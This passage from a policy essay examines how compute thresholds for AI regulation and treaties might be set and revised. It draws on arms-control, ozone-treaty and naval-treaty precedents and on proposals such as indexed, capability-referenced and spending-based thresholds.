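| 10x | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Greater credibility only slowly extends the period for which a fixed number is worth keeping. Doubling that period requires a c of 3, meaning that the benefit of certainty must be three times the harm from the regulator's tenfold error. Even then, a fixed number lasts only about seven years at 3x, while the 150-kiloton limit has lasted more than fifty.

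The model assumes that there is one right value, although regulators with different aims would move the number in opposite directions. It treats a threshold that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount as equally bad, although the two mistakes have different consequences. It also assumes that the fixed figure is correct at first. If legislators set it too high and the right value then rises, the figure gets more accurate before it gets less accurate.

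The model's most important assumption for the EU is that the body with the power to update the threshold will do so. The Commission has not changed its 10^25 threshold, which has therefore grown less accurate, just as a fixed one would. But companies can't count on it staying there, so they lack the certainty that a fixed number would give them.

Legislators could also reset a fixed figure periodically. If they set it correctly every three years, its average error would stay below that of the tenfold-biased regulator indefinitely, assuming gains of 3x a year. The coffee agreements followed this logic, but a legislature would find it hard to meet every deadline and get the number right each time.

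### When fixed numbers give way

In the model, a fixed figure stays the same until someone decides that it has become too inaccurate. Real fixed figures sometimes fail earlier because a government reinterprets or abandons them.

In 1987 the United States and six allies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Under its strictest rules, members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders chose 500 kilograms because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly that much. The regime now has 35 members, who change its rules by consensus, and the two figures have stayed the same for almost forty years. Manufacturers know them well, and Russia has advertised an export version of its Iskander missile with a range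 of 280 kilometres, just under the limit.

The rules treated the American Reaper, a large drone, like a ballistic missile because it can carry more than 500 kilograms over much more than 300 kilometres. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that American companies could not supply. The United States proposed looser rules for slower drones but could not get the other members to agree.

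In July 2020 the Trump administration went ahead alone, announcing that it would treat large drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of advanced military drones like those of crewed aircraft, rather than like those of missiles.

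So the United States kept both figures but stopped applying them in the usual way to the products it most wanted to sell. The regime isn't legally binding, so no court could object. The fixed figures made the departure obvious, as Kydland and Prescott hoped a simple rule would, but other members could do little except complain or do the same.

A government can also leave an agreement. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and in 2019 said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. China had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles in the forbidden range. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left in August.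 Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 kilometres.

The number itself was probably not to blame for the treaty's end, since a different range limit would not have settled an accusation of cheating or brought China into the treaty. But the way it ended illustrates how limits of this kind tend to be dropped entirely rather than loosened, as the two governments went from a complete ban to no limit at all. Domestic thresholds can disappear just as suddenly, as Biden's did, and the risk probably grows as a number becomes less useful to whoever can abolish it.

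### Restraint between governments and duties on firms

A promise between two governments needs a different kind of credibility from a rule for companies. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) describes cooperation between states as two linked stages. The states first bargain over which deal to make, and then have to enforce it. Enforcement resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating while the other complies, but both lose if both cheat. No court can force either government to comply, so each restrains itself mainly because it expects the other to do the same.

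In that situation, it matters a great deal that neither side can move the limit alone. If Moscow could have raised its own limit to 300 kilotons, Washington would have had little reason to keep to 150. Both governments observed the limit for fourteen years before they ratified it, so its credibility didn't come from legal force. Earlier agreements between the same governments may matter too. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014) argue in *Design in Context* that theories of treaty design overlook these agreements, which should influence the terms of new ones.

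The European Commission can demand documents from OpenAI and Mistral and fine them, so it doesn't need them to believe that it will show restraint in return for theirs. If it changes the threshold with reasonable notice, developers may complain, but the law still binds them. They can move some work elsewhere, but they must still follow the Act to sell in the EU.

Companies do have to believe that the Commission will enforce the duties. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* includes bank regulation among its main examples of a similar problem. A government may promise never to rescue a reckless bank, but when a large one is about to fail, a rescue looks better than a crisis. The Commission could likewise be tempted not to enforce the duties for a model that millions of Europeans use at work. A fixed threshold wouldn't remove that temptation, because the Commission could leave 10^25 in place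 and still accept a weak case for exemption or decline to impose a fine.

Competition between companies is closer to the case of two governments. A developer may be willing to pay for thorough safety tests if its rivals must too, but less willing if a rival can get the threshold raised enough to exempt its own models. A fixed number therefore has some value as a mutual promise even in domestic law. But the developer mainly needs equal treatment, and a regulator can provide that with a movable threshold, as long as it changes for everyone at once.

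Governments that capped training runs by treaty would each want assurance that the other couldn't loosen the limit alone, as in 1974, but the same cap would allow more capable models every year. If training efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10^26 operations would after five years allow models that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^28 operations when the governments signed. They would do better with a treaty that had a short term and a fixed date for renegotiation, provided that the old cap stayed in force until they agreed on a new one.

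## Can the number be made to move by rule instead of by discretion?

A treaty that sets a date for renegotiation still requires governments to agree on a new number. They can make that easier by specifying in advance how the number will change, or by making it easier to change in one direction than in the other. Governments have tried such designs for limits on battleships, refrigerants and AI exports. Most of these designs still depend on somebody's judgement, though often less visibly.

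### Tying the threshold to the largest training run

Heim and Koessler call an indexed threshold a "dynamic value". They mention one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date and another equal to that run. The lower threshold sounds attractive because companies have nobody to lobby for a higher figure, and the regulator's workload stays manageable because few models come within a factor of ten of the largest.

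The trouble is that the threshold rises as fast as the training runs do. In the table below, the largest run starts at 10^26 operations and grows fivefold a year, while efficiency improves threefold a year. The last column gives the compute a developer would have needed at the start to match a model just under the later threshold.

| Years from start | Largest run | Threshold at one tenth | Equivalent compute at the start |
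|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^28 |

After about ten months, a developer could match the largest model from the starting date without crossing the threshold. Setting the threshold at a hundredth of the largest run instead of a tenth would only delay this to about 20 months. The faster companies race, the more capable the models they can train without reporting them.

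One company can also move the threshold for all the others. By Epoch's estimates, Gemini Ultra was the largest known model until February 2025, so a one-tenth rule would have put the threshold at 5 × 10^24. xAI's Grok-3 would then have raised it ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. A week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, far above the old threshold but below the new one. Anthropic would have escaped the duties because xAI had released a larger model.

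The public record is a poor basis for an index because companies now publish few of their figures. A regulator could rely on confidential reports instead, but then outsiders couldn't check the threshold.

The index also depends on larger runs remaining the main way to improve models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this suited regulators for several years because larger runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicts what the model will be able to do. If developers find better ways to improve models, the largest run may stop growing, and the threshold will stop rising while the models below it improve. Heim and Koessler want regulators to keep the power to override even a dynamic value, which brings back some of the discretion the formula was supposed to remove.

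This kind of index makes no sense for a cap. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a tenth of the largest to date. The largest run would never grow if everyone complied, so the cap would rise only if someone cheated with a run larger than any before it.

### Tying it to efficiency

An efficiency index would lower the number instead, so that it kept covering the same capabilities:

threshold after t years = starting threshold ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^t

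This suits a cap much better, but someone has to choose a figure for the yearly gain, and published estimates range from 2x to 60x. At 2x, a threshold of 10^25 takes 6.6 years to fall to 10^23, the figure at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. It takes 4.2 years at 3x, two years at 10x, and a little over one year at 60x.

Legislators could write a yearly rate into the law. If they chose 3x a year and the true rate was 6x, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years, and they would have to pass another law to correct it. Or they could tell an agency to measure the rate every year. The agency would then control the threshold through its choice of benchmarks and models, and it would need data from the companies covered by the threshold.

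Tax law has a mild version of this problem. In 2017 the US Congress switched income-tax brackets to a price index that usually rises more slowly, which by itself makes tax bills grow a little faster. But economists have measured inflation for a century, and their estimates differ by only fractions of a percentage point.

### A reference point that foreigners could move

The US government briefly adopted a threshold that depended partly on other developers' models. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced new export controls on advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). Weights are the parameters that training produces, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps them private.

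*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that exporters would have needed authorisation to send many countries the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

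The reasoning is much like the 1990s argument about foreign computers, except that here the control would loosen automatically whenever someone published a stronger open model.

In January 2025 the exemption for weaker closed models probably applied to very few models. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, was trained with well under 10^26 operations, and a closed model above 10^26 would normally have been stronger. A week after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests but used far less pre-training compute than Llama. R1 raised the reference point considerably if open models were ranked by capability, but not if they were ranked by compute. To rank them by capability, officials would have had to decide which tests counted.

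It is also odd to let a foreign company loosen an American rule by publishing a model. That can be sensible for export controls, but copying it into a safety law would be a mistake, because a dangerous open model doesn't make an equally dangerous closed one safer.

Nobody found out how this would work in practice. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would be rescinded. The entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct.

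The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has since proposed a looser approach, in which Congress would tell a federal centre for AI standards to consult companies and write a "dynamic definition" of the most advanced models, based on capabilities relevant to the risks. This would avoid the faults of any single number, but it amounts to giving an agency discretion.

### How the ozone treaty tightens its own numbers

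The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members change agreed limits by vote, and the result binds even those who voted against it. As signed, the treaty required industrial countries to cut their use of the main CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half the 1986 level from mid-1998, and it gave developing countries more time.

Article 2(9) lets the parties change such a schedule through an "adjustment". Panels of experts review the science, the available substitutes and the costs at least every four years. The secretariat then circulates any proposed adjustment six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must try for consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the change. It binds every party without ratification, normally six months after they receive formal notice.

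A change requires two-thirds of the votes and must meet a second condition. Originally, the majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, so the biggest users could block a change by voting together. A later amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

Suppose 80 developing and 40 other countries vote. An adjustment needs 80 votes, including at least 41 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. If all 80 developing countries voted for it and the other 40 voted against, it would fail.

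The parties have used adjustments mostly to speed up the cuts. In 1990 they brought the halving of CFCs forward to 1995, according to a treaty compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission, and added a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the phase-out up to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments bound all parties and took effect in September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

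They did the same with methyl bromide, a pesticide. The 1995 *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* required industrial countries to halve their use by 2005. Two years later the parties moved the halving to 2001 and set 2005 as the date for ending most uses.

The governments appear to have agreed on all these changes by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but other conditions also favoured agreement. The scientific evidence kept supporting lower limits, and companies kept finding substitutes, so the same chemical became easier to give up each year. By contrast, people who want to revise a compute threshold disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

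The adjustment procedure also covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A compute treaty on the same model could lower its threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 within a year or so, but if compute stopped being a useful measure, its members would need an amendment to replace it.

The procedure also requires a treaty with many parties, because in a treaty with two, like the one on nuclear tests, a two-thirds majority means both. The United States and China have accepted that other countries could outvote them on refrigerants, but it is much harder to imagine either accepting that for a technology on which its armed forces depend.

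### What happened to the battleship limits

An escalator clause lets the parties to a treaty exceed a limit if a stated event occurs. The best-known one is in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), in which the United States, France and Britain limited new battleships to 35,000 tons after Japan walked out of the negotiations.

The same treaty had a simpler automatic rule about guns. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, explains that it reduced the largest permitted gun from 16 inches to 14, but only if all five powers that had signed an earlier naval treaty signed this one by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit went back to 16 inches. Everyone could see who had signed, so no one could dispute whether the condition had been met.

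Article 25, on oversized ships, was harder to apply. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke the limits, each party could depart from them as far as it judged necessary for its security. In 1937, British diplomats feared that using it would "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground", according to a State Department telegram.

By early 1938 the three governments suspected Japan of building something bigger than 35,000 tons, but they had no proof. They asked Japan for an assurance that it was not, and Japan refused. In a telegram, the State Department (1938) called the use of Article 25 "open to serious objection" because the evidence was not fully convincing. Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation in 1936, thought Washington could not certify that Japan had broken the limits, according to a memo by Moffat, a State Department official. Davis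 preferred to use another article, on changed circumstances, which would have suspended the limits only for the current year's building programme. The French couldn't confirm the suspicion either, and they warned of the consequences of a first departure from the limits, according to State Department records.

The Americans eventually agreed to use Article 25 and, in a State Department telegram, proposed giving Japan's refusal as the reason. The parties therefore treated Japan's silence as sufficient evidence, although the clause required an actual ship.

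The United States had wanted no new maximum. After three months of talks, the three governments settled on 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament on 30 June that this was more than Britain had wanted but "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached" (Hansard, 1938). He said Britain would stay at 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European navies would too.

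The *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) took effect the day it was signed. Germany accepted similar terms that day, and the Soviet Union followed in July, as the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938) reported.

The suspicion was correct. Japan had begun building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns, in November 1937. According to a press report, *Navy Strength*, Japanese naval circles were still saying in April 1938 that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did. The revised limit of 45,000 tons was well below the size of the ship that had prompted it. American designers used the full 45,000 tons for their next class of battleship. The treaty effectively ended when war broke out in September 1939.

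The escalator clause did better than the British had feared, because the parties replaced one limit with another instead of abandoning limits. But they negotiated the new number under pressure and ended up with the highest figure any of them insisted on. A compute treaty with a similar clause would face the same problem of evidence. Its drafters could at least learn from 1938 and let the parties act when an outsider refuses inspection, without first proving that it has trained a forbidden model.

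### Easier in one direction

Legislators who expect pressure from one side can make a number easy to tighten and hard to loosen. The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol*, for example, required a halving of CFCs unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise.

American law has a stricter example. The Energy Department may raise the minimum efficiency of household appliances but may not lower it. In January 2001, just before Bill Clinton left office, the department raised the minimum rating for central air conditioners from 10 to 13. The Bush administration tried to lower it to 12. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that it could not, even though manufacturers did not yet have to meet the higher standard.

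That rule protected the standard from a change of government, but it would have protected a mistake too. It also gives opponents more reason to fight each increase, because they won't get another chance.

Tightening a compute threshold means lowering it. A rule that only allowed the threshold to be lowered would guard against companies that want to escape the duties. But any start-ups and universities gradually brought in by a lower threshold could get out only through a new law.

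An expiry date can limit the damage. A regulator might have the power to lower the threshold at once, but only for two years unless legislators confirmed the change. If the old threshold returns on expiry, companies that dislike the new one need only delay the vote, whereas they would have to win a vote if the lower threshold stayed until somebody replaced it.

Splitting the power between two bodies works in a similar way. The EU already does this, since the Commission proposes a new threshold and Parliament or the Council can block it. A bolder version would let one body lower the threshold and another raise it. For instance, an independent scientific panel could lower it alone, while the Commission would need Parliament's consent to raise it. The panel would have to be well protected from company influence, and it might be too cautious because it would not bear the costs of the extra duties.

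### Who would change the number in an AI treaty?

Several groups have drafted treaties that would cap training compute worldwide. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. A review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), found that such proposals generally favour lower compute thresholds than those in existing laws.

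The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any run above 10^22. Developers could continue training models that existed before the agreement, but with no more than 10^23 further operations.

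The 10^24 cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and it is slightly below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a strong model from late 2024. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low figure because they think setting the cap too high is far more dangerous than setting it too low, and because they expect training methods to keep improving.

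The 10^23 limit deals with models that developers have already trained. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025, and many were open, so no treaty could recall them. Governments could still stop people from improving them substantially.

Scher and colleagues set the 10^22 figure high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach it at full speed. The draft requires anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach the 10^24 cap.

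A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would propose changes to these numbers. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee it, and either government could veto a change. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that few governments would have to agree to change a number. Other countries would have to accept caps they had no vote on, whereas every party to the ozone treaty has a vote.

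The head of the technical body could also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This power would mostly serve to lower the cap, since it is hard to think of an emergency that requires larger training runs.

The weak point is that a cut expires after 30 days unless both governments approve it. If a new training method made models at 10^24 dangerous, the technical body could cut the cap to 10^23 overnight, but Washington or Beijing could restore the old cap a month later by withholding approval. A developer whose run takes several months might wait for the cut to expire. The two governments also appoint and can dismiss the head of the technical body, which could discourage bold decisions. However, neither government could raise the cap alone, which is the assurance that mattered most in 1974.

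The draft would also slow the improvements in training methods that make revisions necessary. It would restrict research into better methods and allow only approved techniques in runs above 10^22. Suppose the cap starts a hundred times below the level at which models become dangerous. If efficiency improves threefold a year, that margin lasts about four years. If the restrictions cut the rate to 1.3x a year, it lasts more than 17. These rates are illustrative. A ban on research is also much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

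Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent and argue that numbers in treaties prevent disputes over vague wording. But they call their own figures guesses and suggest that a real agreement might leave such details out of the main text, so that the numbers, unlike the test treaty's, could be changed.

### Counting dollars instead of operations

Another way to avoid constant revision is to measure something that changes less over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating companies by how much they spend. Under their sample wording, a developer has extra duties if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

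They think regulators will find training compute increasingly hard to define. If a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count? If a model keeps learning after its release, when does training end? If a regulated model produces a better design, and its developer uses that design to train a smaller model, should the same duties apply to the smaller model? American states might answer these questions differently, so a model could be regulated in one state and not in another.

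A compute threshold also misses some dangers that don't depend on the size of any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A law aimed at companies can cover such failures.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need far fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Legislators can also follow company budgets more easily than training methods. And cheaper chips would no longer bring small developers over the threshold.

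A $1 billion threshold for training runs may need to change more often than its proponents expect. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and chips deliver 49 percent more computation per dollar each year, the cost of the largest run still rises about 3.4-fold a year. Over three years, cost would grow about 38-fold and compute 125-fold. The dollar threshold would therefore go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but companies well behind the leaders could still reach it within a few years.

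Companies might also split their research among several subsidiaries to keep each one under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would be fairly obvious. This seems right for deliberate evasion, but ordinary accounting is harder, because a large technology company could disagree in good faith with a regulator about how much of its cloud computing or chip design counts as AI research.

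A more serious objection is that a spending threshold misses dangerous models from developers who spend less. If methods improve until a company with a $50 million budget can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, the $1 billion rule won't cover that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. They argue that the biggest spenders would still need special attention, because the newest risks are likely to appear in their models first. They also consider combining the two measures, such as by covering any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and spends more than a set amount. California's heavier duties already work this way, but use revenue instead of spending.

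Requiring a company to exceed both figures spares more small companies, but a capable model is not covered if its developer is below either one. Covering any company that exceeds either figure would address more of the risk, but legislators would then have to keep two numbers up to date.

Spending would be a poor basis for an agreement between rival governments. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would find it much harder to audit a foreign company's research budget, let alone the budget of a military laboratory that publishes no accounts.
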